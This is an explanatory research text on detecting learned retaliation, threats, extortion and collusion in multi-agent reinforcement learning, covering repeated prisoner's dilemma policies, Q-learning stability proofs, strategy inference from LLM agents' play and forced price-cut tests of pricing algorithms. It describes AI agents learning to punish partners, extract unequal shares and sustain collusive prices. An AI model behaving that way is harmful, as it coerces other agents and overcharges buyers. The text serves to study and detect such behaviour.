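# Detecting learned retaliation and threat strategies in multi-agent reinforcement learning

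## What counts as retaliation, punishment or a threat in a learned policy

Multi-agent reinforcement learning trains several programs, called agents, in a shared environment. Each agent acts, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward in future. The agents' interests often partly coincide and partly conflict. For example, two sellers both profit from high prices, but each profits even more by undercutting the other. In such mixed-motive games, agents sometimes learn to hurt a partner that departs from a pattern of play, or to extract concessions by being ready to hurt it, even if no programmer wrote a rule telling them to.

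Whether an agent has learned to retaliate, punish or threaten depends on its policy, the rule by which it picks actions. A seller that cuts its price after a rival does might be punishing the rival. It might instead have learned only that low prices sell best against low prices, or its response might be arbitrary because it rarely met that situation in training. The everyday meanings of retaliation, punishment and threat are too vague to distinguish these cases, but the theory of repeated games defines the terms precisely enough to do so.

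### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, use these payoffs, with the agent's own payoff first in each cell:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| Agent defects | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

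The agent earns one point more by defecting, whatever the partner does. It gets 0 instead of −1 if the partner cooperates, and −2 instead of −3 if the partner defects. Mutual defection is therefore the game's only Nash equilibrium, the only pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing its own strategy alone. Both players would still earn more if both cooperated.

Repetition changes the problem because a move now can affect what the other player does later. But if the players knew which round was last, both would defect in it, since there would be no later round to affect. They would then defect in the round before it, and so on back to the start. The textbook chapter *Reputation and Repeated Games* points out that this argument fails in an infinitely repeated game because there is no last round.

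Game theorists add up the payoffs of an endlessly repeated game using a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1. They multiply a payoff one round ahead by γ, a payoff two rounds ahead by γ², and so on. The discount factor can represent patience or the chance that another round will follow. A payoff of x in every round is worth x/(1−γ) in total, so at γ = 0.9 permanent mutual cooperation (−1 per round) is worth −10 and permanent mutual defection (−2 per round) is worth −20.

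### Policies and how agents learn them

An agent cannot answer a defection it does not remember. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, make this point about games played from the screen image alone, where the current picture holds no record of the partner's past conduct. In the prisoner's dilemma a memory of one round is enough for simple retaliation. The agent can then find itself in four situations, and a policy without randomness is a table of four entries. Sixteen such tables exist. Three of them matter most here, and each begins by cooperating:

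| What happened last round | Tit-for-tat | Grim trigger | Pavlov |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | cooperate | cooperate | cooperate |
| Agent cooperated, partner defected | defect | defect | defect |
| Agent defected, partner cooperated | cooperate | defect | defect |
| Both defected | defect | defect | cooperate |

Tit-for-tat copies the partner's last move. Grim trigger cooperates until somebody defects, then defects forever. Pavlov, also known as win-stay, lose-shift, repeats its last move after a good payoff (0 or −1) and switches after a bad one (−2 or −3).

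Q-learning is one way an agent can arrive at such a table. For every situation s and action a, the agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the discounted reward it will collect if it takes a now and its best-looking actions afterwards. After each round it nudges the estimate towards what it has just experienced:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward received, s′ is the situation that followed, a′ ranges over the actions available there, and α sets the size of the update. The agent mostly takes the action with the highest estimate, but occasionally takes a random one to explore. Designers usually phase out the random actions during training. In larger environments a neural network replaces the table, so nobody can read the policy entry by entry.

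Researchers usually train several agents together by running this procedure separately for each one. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017), each agent treats the other as part of the environment, which keeps changing because the other agent is learning too. Foerster and colleagues call an agent that improves its own payoff in this way, without modelling the other's learning, a naive learner.

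As exploration fades, an agent gets plenty of practice in situations that arise in normal play (on-path) but very little in those that arise only after a departure from it (off-path). Retaliation is a response to a departure, so it lies entirely in the off-path entries of the policy, where the agent has had little practice.

### When a response deters

Suppose the agent plays grim trigger. A partner who always cooperates gets −1 per round, worth −1/(1−γ). A partner who defects gets 0 at once, and can then do no better than −2 in every later round, worth −2γ/(1−γ). Cooperation is at least as good when

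−1/(1−γ) ≥ −2γ/(1−γ), that is, when γ ≥ 0.5.

A partner with a discount factor below 0.5 is too impatient for the later losses to outweigh the immediate gain. In *Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma*, Usui and Ueda (2021) derive the general threshold (T−R)/(T−P), where T is the lone defector's payoff, R the payoff of mutual cooperation and P that of mutual defection.

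Pavlov's threshold in the same paper is (T−R)/(R−P), which equals 1 with these payoffs, so no discount factor below 1 exceeds it. Pavlov responds to a defection by defecting in the next round, but this reduces the partner's payoff too little to deter defection. The table gives the partner's total payoff at γ = 0.9 for three plans against four policies.

| Agent's policy | Partner always cooperates | Partner defects once, then always cooperates | Partner always defects |
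|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | −10 | −9 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | −10 | −10.8 | −18 |
| Grim trigger | −10 | −27 | −18 |
| Pavlov | −10 | −27 | −9.5 |

If a partner defects once and then goes back to cooperating, Pavlov punishes it as harshly as grim trigger does. Pavlov now earns 0 from defecting, so it keeps defecting, and the partner loses 3 in every round from then on. But a partner that keeps defecting meets cooperation every other round and ends up with −9.5, slightly better than its present payoff of −10. Testing only the first plan would therefore overstate how well Pavlov deters defection. Since −9.5 is the best anyone can do against Pavlov, the difference of about half a point is the best-response gain, which is what an agent could earn above its present payoff by playing optimally against its partner's fixed policy.

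Tit-for-tat deters every plan at γ = 0.9, but retaliating can leave a player worse off than forgiving. Suppose two tit-for-tat players meet and one defects by accident. If the victim retaliates, as tit-for-tat requires, the two fall into alternating defections and the victim gets −14.2. If it overlooks the defection, cooperation resumes and the victim gets −10. In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, strategies must remain best responses after every possible history, including histories that never occur. Tit-for-tat fails that standard here at every discount factor except exactly 0.5. A pair of tit-for-tat players is still a Nash equilibrium, as Foerster and colleagues list it, because neither player gains by leaving the cooperative path. Lerer and Peysakhovich deny that the pair is an equilibrium at all, which is right only under the stricter concept. Usui and Ueda find that only three of the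 sixteen tables can be optimal against a copy of themselves over a range of discount factors: grim trigger, Pavlov and permanent defection. Pavlov does not qualify with the payoffs used here.

### Simple penal codes

Grim trigger is one case of a general recipe, which Fudenberg and Maskin credit to Friedman, of reverting permanently to the one-shot Nash equilibrium after any deviation. Abreu (1988), in *On the Theory of Infinitely Repeated Games with Discounting*, found a family of easily described strategies that can sustain every outcome that any pure-strategy subgame-perfect equilibrium can. Each strategy specifies one main path of play and one punishment path for each player. Sivachandran and Paleja (2026), in *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games*, describe how players use these paths in three rules. Players follow the main path until one of them deviates alone.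 They then switch at once to that player's punishment path, even if the deviation was from a punishment already under way. If several players deviate together, play continues as before.

The punishment is the same whatever the offence. A player tempted to dodge its own punishment finds that dodging restarts it.

Such a set of paths is a simple penal code if nobody gains by deviating at any point on any of them:

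gain from deviating now ≤ γ × (value of continuing − value of one's own punishment path),

with both values counted from the next round. Take mutual cooperation as the main path and k rounds of mutual defection, followed by a return to cooperation, as the punishment. Defecting gains 1. The punishment costs 1 in each of its k rounds, or γ + γ² + … + γᵏ in all. One round of punishment never suffices, and one round is what two Pavlov players inflict on each other after a lone defection. Two rounds deter from γ ≈ 0.62, three from γ ≈ 0.54, and an endless punishment from 0.5, as before.

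The equilibrium condition also holds when every path is permanent mutual defection. Sivachandran and Paleja call a code trivial when all its paths coincide, as they do here. No player can gain by deviating even though none is punishing another, so an equilibrium alone is not evidence of punishment.

### Retaliation, punishment, threats and extortion

Retaliation is a response that lowers another agent's payoff and is triggered by something that agent did, such as tit-for-tat's defection after a defection. A response can count as retaliation whether or not it gives the other agent a reason to avoid the triggering action. For example, an agent might defect every tenth round by default and respond to its partner's defection only by moving its next scheduled defection earlier. The partner is harmed sooner but not more often, so a patient partner loses almost nothing by defecting.

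Punishment is retaliation that makes departing from a pattern of play less rewarding. Pavlov punishes defection in this sense. At γ = 0.9, a partner who defects once, defects again during the punishing round and then cooperates gains 0.1 over cooperating throughout, whereas a single defection against an unconditional cooperator would gain a full point. Pavlov does not deter defection, however, because deterrence requires that no deviation leaves the partner better off.

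An agent that harms another is not necessarily retaliating or punishing. Raihani and Bshary (2019), in *Punishment*, review experiments in which people pay to hurt others and conclude that the motive is often competition, since the punisher comes out ahead of the target whether or not the target reforms. Learning agents can have the same incentive. In the Gathering game of Leibo and colleagues, two agents collect apples and can tag each other with a beam that temporarily removes the victim. Tagging earns no reward, but it leaves all the apples to the shooter, and agents trained where apples were scarce used the beam more. Frequent beam use is learned aggression, but a count of shots cannot show whether it is also retaliation.

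A threat is a disposition to harm another agent unless it complies. Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, defines a threat between states as a pledge to harm an opponent who acts against one's wishes. A Q-learner's table can encode this disposition without any pledge. Grim trigger's three defecting entries are a threat in this sense even if the agent never uses them.

Extortion uses a conditional response to get more than an equal share of the gains from cooperation. Suppose an agent cooperates for two rounds and defects in the third, over and over, as long as its partner cooperates throughout, and defects for ever if the partner once refuses. The partner averages −1.67 per round, the agent −0.67. Refusing would bring the partner −2, so at γ = 0.9 it does best to comply at every point in the cycle, although the agent takes four fifths of what the two gain over mutual defection.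 (Extortion that works through probabilities has an algebra of its own, which the section on opponent shaping covers.)

### Why ordinary play does not reveal a threat

Two grim-trigger agents that start by cooperating will cooperate in every round, and so will two agents that cooperate unconditionally. The two pairs produce identical logs however long they play, because their policies differ only in how they respond to defection, and neither pair ever defects. Slantchev notes that a threat burdens its maker only when it fails, since a successful threat doesn't have to be carried out.

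Biologists have the same difficulty with animals. *Resolving social conflict among females without overt aggression* describes a model of infanticide in which a female can kill a rival's offspring but may mistake her own offspring for the rival's. If she is bad at telling them apart, her threat is not credible, so the rival breeds and no killing follows. If she is good at it, the rival never breeds, so there are no offspring to kill. Infanticide occurs only when her ability is in between. An absence of harm can therefore mean either that there is no threat or that the threat works perfectly.

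*The role of threats in animal cooperation* (Cant, 2010) suggests testing for a threat by breaking the rule it would enforce and observing the response. Coral gobies live in groups ranked by size, with a steady gap between neighbouring ranks, and evictions are rare. When Wong and colleagues paired fish in the laboratory, dominant fish tolerated much smaller companions but forcibly evicted those closer to them in size than any neighbours in rank in natural groups. The equivalent test for learned policies is to override one agent's action briefly and record how the other responds. Training logs can partly substitute for this test because random exploration also breaks the pattern, but the responses they record come from policies that are still changing.

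### Five questions for any claimed case

1. Does the agent's behaviour depend on what the other agent did? Myerson (2018), in *Problems of Credible Strategic Conditionality in Deterrence*, measures a threat's deterrent value by the chance that it is carried out after a provocation minus the chance that it is carried out anyway. An agent that always defects does harm in every round and scores zero. Dependence is a low bar, though. Sivachandran and Paleja speak of a punishment strategy whenever an agent's choices after a defection differ enough from its choices after cooperation. Tit-for-tat meets that definition, and so does its mirror image, which rewards defection with cooperation.

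2. Does it respond to harmful departures in particular? The prisoner's dilemma cannot settle this, because the only way to leave mutual cooperation is to do harm. In a pricing game a seller can also depart by raising its price, which helps its rival. If the rival reacts to that exactly as it reacts to a price cut, it may be responding to change as such. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, add a caution: a genuine trigger rule may react to any departure from the prescribed path, upward ones included. A negative answer weakens the case for punishment without refuting it.

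3. Does the response make every deviation unprofitable? The Pavlov row in the table of plans is the reason for the word "every". Once testers freeze a policy, which means switching off its learning and exploration, the partner faces an ordinary one-player optimisation problem. In a small game a computer can solve that problem exactly, and a best-response gain of zero means deterrence. A positive answer here counts as punishment only alongside a positive answer to the first question, because permanent mutual defection passes this test as well.

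4. Does the agent keep the behaviour with a new partner? Two agents that learned together may have settled into a routine that works only between them. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso argue that a claim about punishment is a claim about the agent, that it carries a rule for detecting and answering deviations, and that testing the pair which trained together cannot separate such a rule from a convention of the pair. Re-matching frozen agents from separate training runs can.

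5. For threats, does the agent use the response to gain more than an equal share? Grim trigger against a cooperator yields −1 each, while the agent with the three-round cycle turns the same conditional structure to its own advantage.

### Learned and built-in punishment

All five questions can have clear answers even when an agent never learned to punish and its designers wrote the punishment themselves. Lerer and Peysakhovich built such an agent for games too complex for a four-entry table. They first train two policies, one rewarded for the agent's own payoff and one for the sum of both players' payoffs. A hand-written rule then switches between them. At each step the agent estimates how much its partner has gained by not acting cooperatively, and adds this to a running balance. When the balance passes a threshold, the agent plays the selfish policy for k steps, with k calculated so that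 the partner loses more than it gained. Under idealised conditions, they prove that a fully informed partner does best to cooperate whenever the agent is cooperating. This proof establishes deterrence, but it doesn't show how often reinforcement learning produces punishment unaided, because Lerer and Peysakhovich specified the trigger and the length of the penalty. Foerster and colleagues also distinguish reciprocity that emerges from a learning rule from reciprocity coded into the algorithm.

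Many designs fall in between. Designers may supply an action whose only effect is to hurt other agents, as with the beam in Gathering, and leave the agents to find a use for it. If the designers also reward agents for hurting wrongdoers, the resulting punishment shows mainly that the agents pursue the reward they were given.

Hand-written policies can serve as a control. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso wrote two punishing rules by hand into the same kind of table that their pricing agents learn. One rule responded to a five-period price cut with exactly five periods of low prices before raising them again, while the other kept prices low permanently. A table of that size can therefore represent punishment, so when trained agents don't learn to punish, the cause is the learning process.

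## Q-learners in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

A Q-learner that remembers one round stores eight numbers, one for each of the two moves after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. After each outcome it plays the move with the higher number, so the eight numbers determine a policy table with four entries. Anyone who can see the numbers can check directly for retaliation. The agent retaliates if it cooperates after mutual cooperation but defects after its partner alone has defected.

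Usui and Ueda worked out what the numbers should be for a learner whose partner plays Pavlov. Their payoffs were 6 for a lone defector, 4 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection and 0 for a lone cooperator. With a discount factor of 0.9 the values are:

| What happened last round | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting | Learner's move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 40 | 39.3 | cooperate |
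| Learner cooperated, partner defected | 33.3 | 37 | defect |
| Learner defected, partner cooperated | 33.3 | 37 | defect |
| Both defected | 40 | 39.3 | cooperate |

The learner's best reply to Pavlov is Pavlov, and the simulated Q-learner learned it. The second row of its Q-table shows that it retaliates. The first row shows how strongly its partner's retaliation deters it, since defecting after mutual cooperation would leave it 0.7 worse off. So we can tell whether an agent retaliates from its own table, but we need to look at its partner's table to see whether that retaliation deters the partner.

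But a learner's value estimates can be badly wrong for moves it has rarely tried. In another simulation, Usui and Ueda gave the learner a grim-trigger partner and a discount factor of 0.2. With these payoffs, grim trigger deters defection only when the discount factor is above 0.4, so the learner should have ended up always defecting. Instead it learned grim trigger and kept cooperating. Its partner never cooperated again after a defection, so the learner could defect against a cooperator only once per game. At a learning rate of 0.2, a single update moves an estimate just a fifth of the way to its target, and the learner never found out that defecting would bring a higher return. When Usui and Ueda made the partner break its own rule 1% of the time, mutual cooperation kept returning, which gave the learner enough practice to learn to defect. An agent that cooperates under a threat may therefore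 not have defected often enough to learn whether the threat outweighs the gain.

### Which tables are stable

A table is stable if a learner whose partner plays it ends up learning the same table. The three tables that Usui and Ueda singled out (always-defect, grim trigger and Pavlov) are stable.

Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, find the same three strategies for self-play, in which both players act from one shared set of Q-values. Their summary table includes grim trigger and marks a rule called lose-shift as unstable, although one sentence in their introduction lists lose-shift in place of grim trigger.

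Lose-shift cooperates after mutual defection and defects in the other three situations. This strategy cannot last. After mutual defection, a lose-shift partner will cooperate in the next round and defect in the one after, whatever the learner does. In that next round, the learner gets the mutual-cooperation payoff R if it cooperates and the larger lone-defector payoff T if it defects. Its later payoffs are the same either way, so it learns to defect.

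Tit-for-tat fails because forgiving a tit-for-tat player earns more reward than retaliating, as the example of the accidental defection showed. A sufficiently patient learner therefore stops retaliating, and a partner that keeps learning can then exploit it.

Bertrand and colleagues also prove that Pavlov remains stable only if the agents explore randomly rarely enough, since each accidental defection sets off a round of mutual punishment and reduces the value of cooperating.

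### From always-defect to Pavlov

Learning can stop at any stable strategy, but stability alone doesn't determine which one the agents will reach. Always-defect is stable whatever the discount factor, but Bertrand and colleagues prove that agents that begin there leave if their starting Q-values are optimistic, meaning higher than the returns their actual play can deliver.

The basic version of the proof has no random moves. Both agents start with an always-defect table, and the last round was mutual defection. In the experiments T is 3.8, R is 3.6, P (mutual defection) is 2 and S (lone cooperation) is 1.8, with a discount factor of 0.6. Permanent mutual defection is then worth 2/(1−0.6) = 5 and permanent cooperation 9. Alternating between the two, starting with defection, is worth 6.5. With these numbers the proof requires that

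- the value of cooperating after mutual defection starts between 5 and 6.5;
- the value of cooperating after mutual cooperation starts between 6.5 and 9, and above the value of defecting after mutual defection.

Suppose the initial Q-values after mutual defection are 6 for cooperating and 7 for defecting, and those after mutual cooperation are 8 for cooperating and 8.5 for defecting. Learning then has three phases.

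1. **Always-defect to lose-shift.** Both agents defect every round, so they update only the value of defecting after mutual defection. It sinks from 7 towards its true worth of 5. When it drops below 6, cooperating looks better in that situation and the table becomes lose-shift.

2. **Lose-shift to Pavlov.** The agents now cooperate after mutual defection but still defect after mutual cooperation, so they alternate between the two. The value of cooperating after mutual defection rises. The value of defecting after mutual cooperation falls from 8.5 towards 6.5, and once it passes 8 the agents start to cooperate after mutual cooperation as well.

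3. **Staying with Pavlov.** From here on both cooperate in every round. They update only the value of cooperating after mutual cooperation, which climbs from 8 towards 9, so no other move overtakes it.

Halving the learning rate roughly doubles the length of each phase. The agents would never have left always-defect if the Q-value of cooperating after mutual defection had started below 5, and they would have alternated forever if the Q-value of cooperating after mutual cooperation had started below 6.5.

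Neither agent defects alone in this sequence, because they share a table and make no random moves, so they always choose the same action. Pavlov retaliates because two of its entries prescribe defection after either player has defected alone. Those entries are left over from the always-defect start, and learning changed only the other two. The proof therefore explains how the agents learn to cooperate, but it doesn't show them learning to retaliate.

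The proof for the version with random moves is similar. Its first step shows that random moves are too rare to overturn the initial preference for defection, except after mutual defection, and the second step uses a similar argument. With small enough learning and exploration rates, the agents reach "Pavlov or lose-shift" with a probability as close to 1 as desired. Bertrand and colleagues count both strategies as cooperative, although two lose-shift players spend half their rounds in mutual defection.

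Their deep Q-learning runs, which replaced the table with a small neural network, are better evidence that training can produce the retaliatory entries. The network first played 500 iterations against a random player. This taught it to always defect, but also left it with optimistic values because a random partner cooperates half the time. The network then played against itself while the exploration rate fell from 0.5 to 0.01. It had only four possible inputs, so the researchers could still tabulate its policy by feeding in each one.

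On average across the runs, the agents first began to cooperate after a partner's lone defection, then after mutual defection, and then after mutual cooperation. Around iteration 6,000, they finally went back to defecting after a partner's lone defection, which completed the Pavlov strategy. The agents thus lost the retaliation they started with and later relearned it through training.

### How often learning ends in cooperation

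Bertrand and colleagues also ran the tabular learner 100 times at each of many combinations of learning rate and exploration rate. Every run started with optimistic values and lasted 2,000 rounds. Cooperation was more likely when both rates were lower, and no run ended in cooperation at an exploration rate of 0.2. They say this is because Pavlov is no longer stable with so many random moves. But by the formula in their appendix, Pavlov stays stable in this game up to an exploration rate of about 0.25, so the random moves may instead have prevented the agents from reaching it. We can't tell from the results what share of the cooperative runs ended in Pavlov, because they aren't separated by strategy.

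Self-play makes cooperation easier to prove because the agents can never disagree about what to do next. Barfuss and Meylahn (2022), in *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation*, instead studied two learners with separate Q-tables. A high weight on future rewards helped them cooperate. Bertrand and colleagues summarise the results as showing that such pairs cooperate "most of the time" and drift between several strategies, with Pavlov the most common on average. The strategy a tester finds in a frozen policy therefore depends partly on when training stopped.

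Payoffs also affect cooperation. Schaefer (2022), in *On the Emergence of Cooperation*, simulated pairs of Q-learners with one-round memory and could predict from the parameters of the game when error-proof cooperative strategies would emerge. His predictor comes from a model in evolutionary game theory in which successful strategies spread through a population subject to random disturbances. Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Cooperation*, compared Q-learners with human players in the same games. Largely the same factors raised cooperation in both, but the algorithms cooperated less than people when cooperation was very risky.

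### One defection against Pavlov

Even when a run ends in Pavlov, its retaliation may not deter defection. To check, a tester can take two Pavlov agents that have been cooperating, force one of them (the partner) to defect once, and then let both follow their tables. The payoffs here are 0, −1, −2 and −3, from the first prisoner's dilemma table above.

| Round | Agent | Partner | Agent's payoff | Partner's payoff | Partner's payoff without the defection |
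|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cooperates | defects (forced) | −3 | 0 | −1 |
| 2 | defects | defects | −2 | −2 | −1 |
| 3 | cooperates | cooperates | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 4 onwards | cooperates | cooperates | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The partner profits from defecting, even though the agent answers the defection at once and cooperation resumes a round later, as in a textbook punishment. The partner gains 1 in round 1 and loses 1 in round 2. Discounting reduces the later loss to γ, so the partner's net gain is 1−γ, which is positive for every discount factor below 1.

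The partner can also do it again. If it defects in every round, it collects the same profit every second round, for a total of

(1−γ)(1 + γ² + γ⁴ + …) = 1/(1+γ).

This is the general formula for the best-response gain against Pavlov, which was about half a point at γ = 0.9 and stays above one half as γ approaches 1.

In general the defector gains T−R at once and loses R−P one round later, so Pavlov deters when

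T − R ≤ γ(R − P), that is, when γ ≥ (T−R)/(R−P).

Usui and Ueda add the condition T + P < 2R, which just says that this threshold lies below 1. It does so in the other two games, though not with the payoffs in the trace:

| Payoffs (T, R, P, S) | Gain in round 1 | Loss in round 2 | Threshold for γ | Partner's net gain at γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, −1, −2, −3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | +0.1 |
| 6, 4, 1, 0 (Usui and Ueda) | 2 | 3 | 0.67 | −0.7 |
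| 3.8, 3.6, 2, 1.8 (Bertrand and colleagues) | 0.2 | 1.6 | 0.125 | −1.24 |

The −0.7 in the middle row is the gap between 40 and 39.3 in the table of Q-values at the start. A forced-deviation test would produce the same moves in all three games because the policy is the same in each. Only the payoffs show that retaliation deters defection in two of the games but not in the other. Bertrand and colleagues' agents also had an unusually small temptation to defect, since defecting against a cooperator gained them 0.2, while a round of mutual defection lost them 1.6.

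### Inferring the rule from play

Often a tester has no access to the Q-values and sees only the moves. Economists have long faced this problem with human players, and in 2011 Pedro Dal Bó and Guillaume Fréchette introduced the Strategy Frequency Estimation Method to deal with it. The analyst lists candidate strategies and assumes that each player follows one of them, with an occasional error. If a strategy prescribes the move a player actually made in m rounds out of n, and errors have probability e, then the strategy would produce that record with probability

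(1−e)ᵐ eⁿ⁻ᵐ.

The analyst then finds the error rate and the population share of each strategy that together make the full set of records most likely. This gives an estimate for the population, such as 40% tit-for-tat, but doesn't firmly identify any one player's strategy.

Kasberger and colleagues applied this method to their Q-learners. As Anwar and Georgalos (2026) report in *Playing Against the Machine*, algorithms that kept the same partner rarely used grim trigger. They cooperated by using Pavlov and a cycling strategy called win-shift-lose-shift, which people hardly ever play. This strategy changes its move after every round, good or bad, so two players who use it and start with the same move alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. No table that alternates this way is stable in Usui and Ueda's analysis. Some of the Q-learners therefore seem to have settled into patterns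 that the theory of stable tables does not predict.

The method cannot separate strategies that would have made the same moves, so after unbroken mutual cooperation the formula gives an unconditional cooperator and a grim-trigger player equal probability. Anwar and Georgalos ran into this problem in an experiment in which 234 people played repeated games, most of them against the language model GPT-5.2. Once the players could chat, they cooperated so often that few games departed from mutual cooperation. Anwar and Georgalos therefore present their estimates as strategies consistent with the play, and do not claim to cleanly separate conditional from unconditional cooperators.

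Even a defection may not settle the matter, as a short game shows. Here the agent is in fact playing Pavlov:

| Round | Agent | Partner | Rules that fit the agent's moves so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cooperates | cooperates | always cooperate, tit-for-tat, grim trigger, Pavlov |
| 2 | cooperates | cooperates | the same four |
| 3 | cooperates | defects | the same four |
| 4 | defects | cooperates | tit-for-tat, grim trigger, Pavlov |
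| 5 | defects | cooperates | grim trigger, Pavlov |
| 6 | defects | defects | grim trigger, Pavlov |
| 7 | cooperates | cooperates | Pavlov |

The agent retaliates after its partner defects in round 3, but this alone doesn't show how long the retaliation lasts or what it depends on. We can rule out tit-for-tat only because the agent kept defecting after the partner returned to cooperation in round 4. Grim trigger and Pavlov differ only after mutual defection, so we need the partner's second defection, in round 6, to distinguish them. A tester who forces a single defection and then has the partner cooperate will never be able to tell these two strategies apart.

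Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, measured how common the problem is. Six commercial language models each played ten-round games against copies of themselves, producing 24,000 individual records. A program compared each record with four rules (always cooperate, always defect, tit-for-tat and Pavlov) and accepted a rule only if it matched every move. Their figures imply that about 23% of the records fit exactly one rule, 17% fit several and 60% fit none. The four rules did not include grim trigger, and adding it could only have increased the number of rules that fit a given record.

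When a record of play fits no rule, an analyst can still count the moves that deviate from the closest rule. Han and colleagues report averages between 0.27 and 2.19 such moves out of ten for the five models in their main analysis, at the smallest and largest payoffs they tried. This count measures how far play departs from the textbook rules, but it weights all deviations equally. A missing retaliation matters far more for deterrence than a stray defection during mutual cooperation, yet each counts as one move.

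Trained classifiers can also label unclear cases. Han and colleagues trained an LSTM, a neural network that reads a sequence step by step, on artificial games in which the true rule was known. It identified the correct rule in 98.5% of held-out games similar to its training data. Accuracy fell to 93.6% when 10% of the moves were errors and to 81.1% when 20% were.

These figures describe a favourable case. The artificial players faced random opponents, so they met all four situations often, whereas two cooperative agents may never leave mutual cooperation. Every artificial player also followed one of the four rules, and the classifier cannot label a record "none of these". Of the records it labelled tit-for-tat, 94.6% fit no rule exactly, as did 97.1% of those it labelled Pavlov. Where several rules fit, it nearly always assigned unconditional cooperation, so it would have labelled any retaliators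 that were never provoked as unconditional cooperators.

Many of the same researchers had earlier tested classifiers in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2025). Simpler classifiers did well on error-free games but lost accuracy when 5% of moves were errors, while an LSTM still reached about 94%. To screen out doubtful cases, the researchers kept only labels to which the LSTM gave a probability above 0.9. Pavlov accounted for 46.5% of the remaining labels for Llama 3.1 405B and 34.1% for GPT-4o.

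But a classifier that must divide its probability among four rules can put more than 0.9 on the closest one even when the player keeps breaking it. The 2026 paper drops the cut-off and takes a label to mean only that the player resembles that rule. It also finds that each model's next move generally depended more on its own last move than on its partner's, so the tit-for-tat and Pavlov labels are weak evidence of retaliation.

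## Pricing algorithms and the forced price cut

A tester can spot punishment by reading a four-entry prisoner's dilemma table, but not by reading the 225-entry table of a seller that chooses among 15 prices and remembers the last pair of prices. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) instead tested for punishment by forcing one of two trained sellers to cut its price for a single round. Other researchers have since applied this forced-deviation test to other algorithms and markets, with very different results.

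### The pricing game

Two sellers set their prices at the same moment in every round. Buyers choose between the two products or buy neither, and seller 1 sells the quantity

q₁ = exp((a₁ − p₁)/μ) / [ exp((a₁ − p₁)/μ) + exp((a₂ − p₂)/μ) + exp(a₀/μ) ].

Seller 1's profit for the round is (p₁ − c₁) q₁, and seller 2's formulas are the same with the labels swapped. A seller's price is p, the quality of its product is a, its cost per unit is c, and the appeal of buying nothing is a₀. The smaller μ is, the more readily buyers switch to the cheaper product. Economists call this logit demand. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues set both qualities to 2, both costs to 1, a₀ to 0 and μ to 0.25.

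With these values, the Nash equilibrium of a single round has both sellers charging about 1.47 and earning 0.223 each. They would earn the most together by charging about 1.92, which brings each of them 0.337. The 15 permitted prices run in equal steps from 1.43 to 1.97. A collusion index shows where an outcome lies between the two benchmarks:

(average profit − Nash profit) / (monopoly profit − Nash profit).

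It is 0 under competition and 1 when the sellers together act as a monopolist.

The sellers use the same Q-learning rule as the agents in the prisoner's dilemma, with a discount factor of 0.95. Each stores 3,375 values, one for every price in every situation. In the main experiment, the learning rate was 0.15, and the rate of random pricing fell slowly enough that exploration alone updated each value about 20 times. Training stopped once neither seller's preferred price had changed in any situation for 100,000 rounds. The average collusion index across 1,000 pairs trained this way was 0.85.

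High prices alone aren't evidence of punishment, because the sellers might have failed to discover that undercutting is profitable. Calvano and colleagues therefore also trained sellers for whom punishment was impossible or pointless. Sellers without memory can't respond to a price cut, and they ended up only slightly above the competitive outcome. Sellers with a discount factor of 0.35, who gave little weight to future profits, reached an index of 0.16, and the spacing of the permitted prices could account for 0.12 of that. The same algorithm therefore learned roughly competitive pricing when punishment couldn't sustain higher prices.

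### One forced cut, step by step

1. Fix both learned policies and let the sellers charge their usual prices.
2. For one round, make one seller charge the price that earns it the most in that round. Its rival still charges its usual price, because it can't see the cut coming.
3. Return control to the first seller's own policy and record both prices until they settle.
4. Add up the first seller's discounted profits and compare them with what it would have earned without the cut.

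The most common resting price among pairs that settled on a single price was 1.78. The table applies the demand formula to the average prices that Calvano and colleagues report for such pairs:

| Round | Forced seller's price | Rival's price | Forced seller's profit | Change from usual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cut | 1.78 | 1.78 | 0.323 | – |
| 1 | 1.62 (forced) | 1.78 | 0.355 | +0.032 |
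| 2 | 1.55 | 1.55 | 0.254 | −0.069 |

The forced seller's loss in round 2 is already twice its gain in round 1. Prices then climb gradually and in most cases return to their old level after five to seven rounds. By then the forced seller has lost 3–4% of its total discounted profit. The cut is unprofitable in more than 95% of the 1,000 pairs.

Calvano and colleagues interpret this price war and recovery as a learned scheme of punishment and reward. They point out that when the forced seller cuts its price only slightly, from 1.78 to 1.74, both sellers drop to about 1.55 in the next round, whereas a system merely drifting back to its resting point would raise its prices. The forced seller also lowers its own price as soon as it regains control, even though its rival's last price was still high, as if it had learned to expect the war. Across 10,000 combinations of learning and exploration rates,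 harsher responses were correlated with higher profits (0.76).

None of the pairs learned grim trigger. The researchers argue that sellers who explore at random would soon set off a permanent price war, so only strategies that restore cooperation can survive training.

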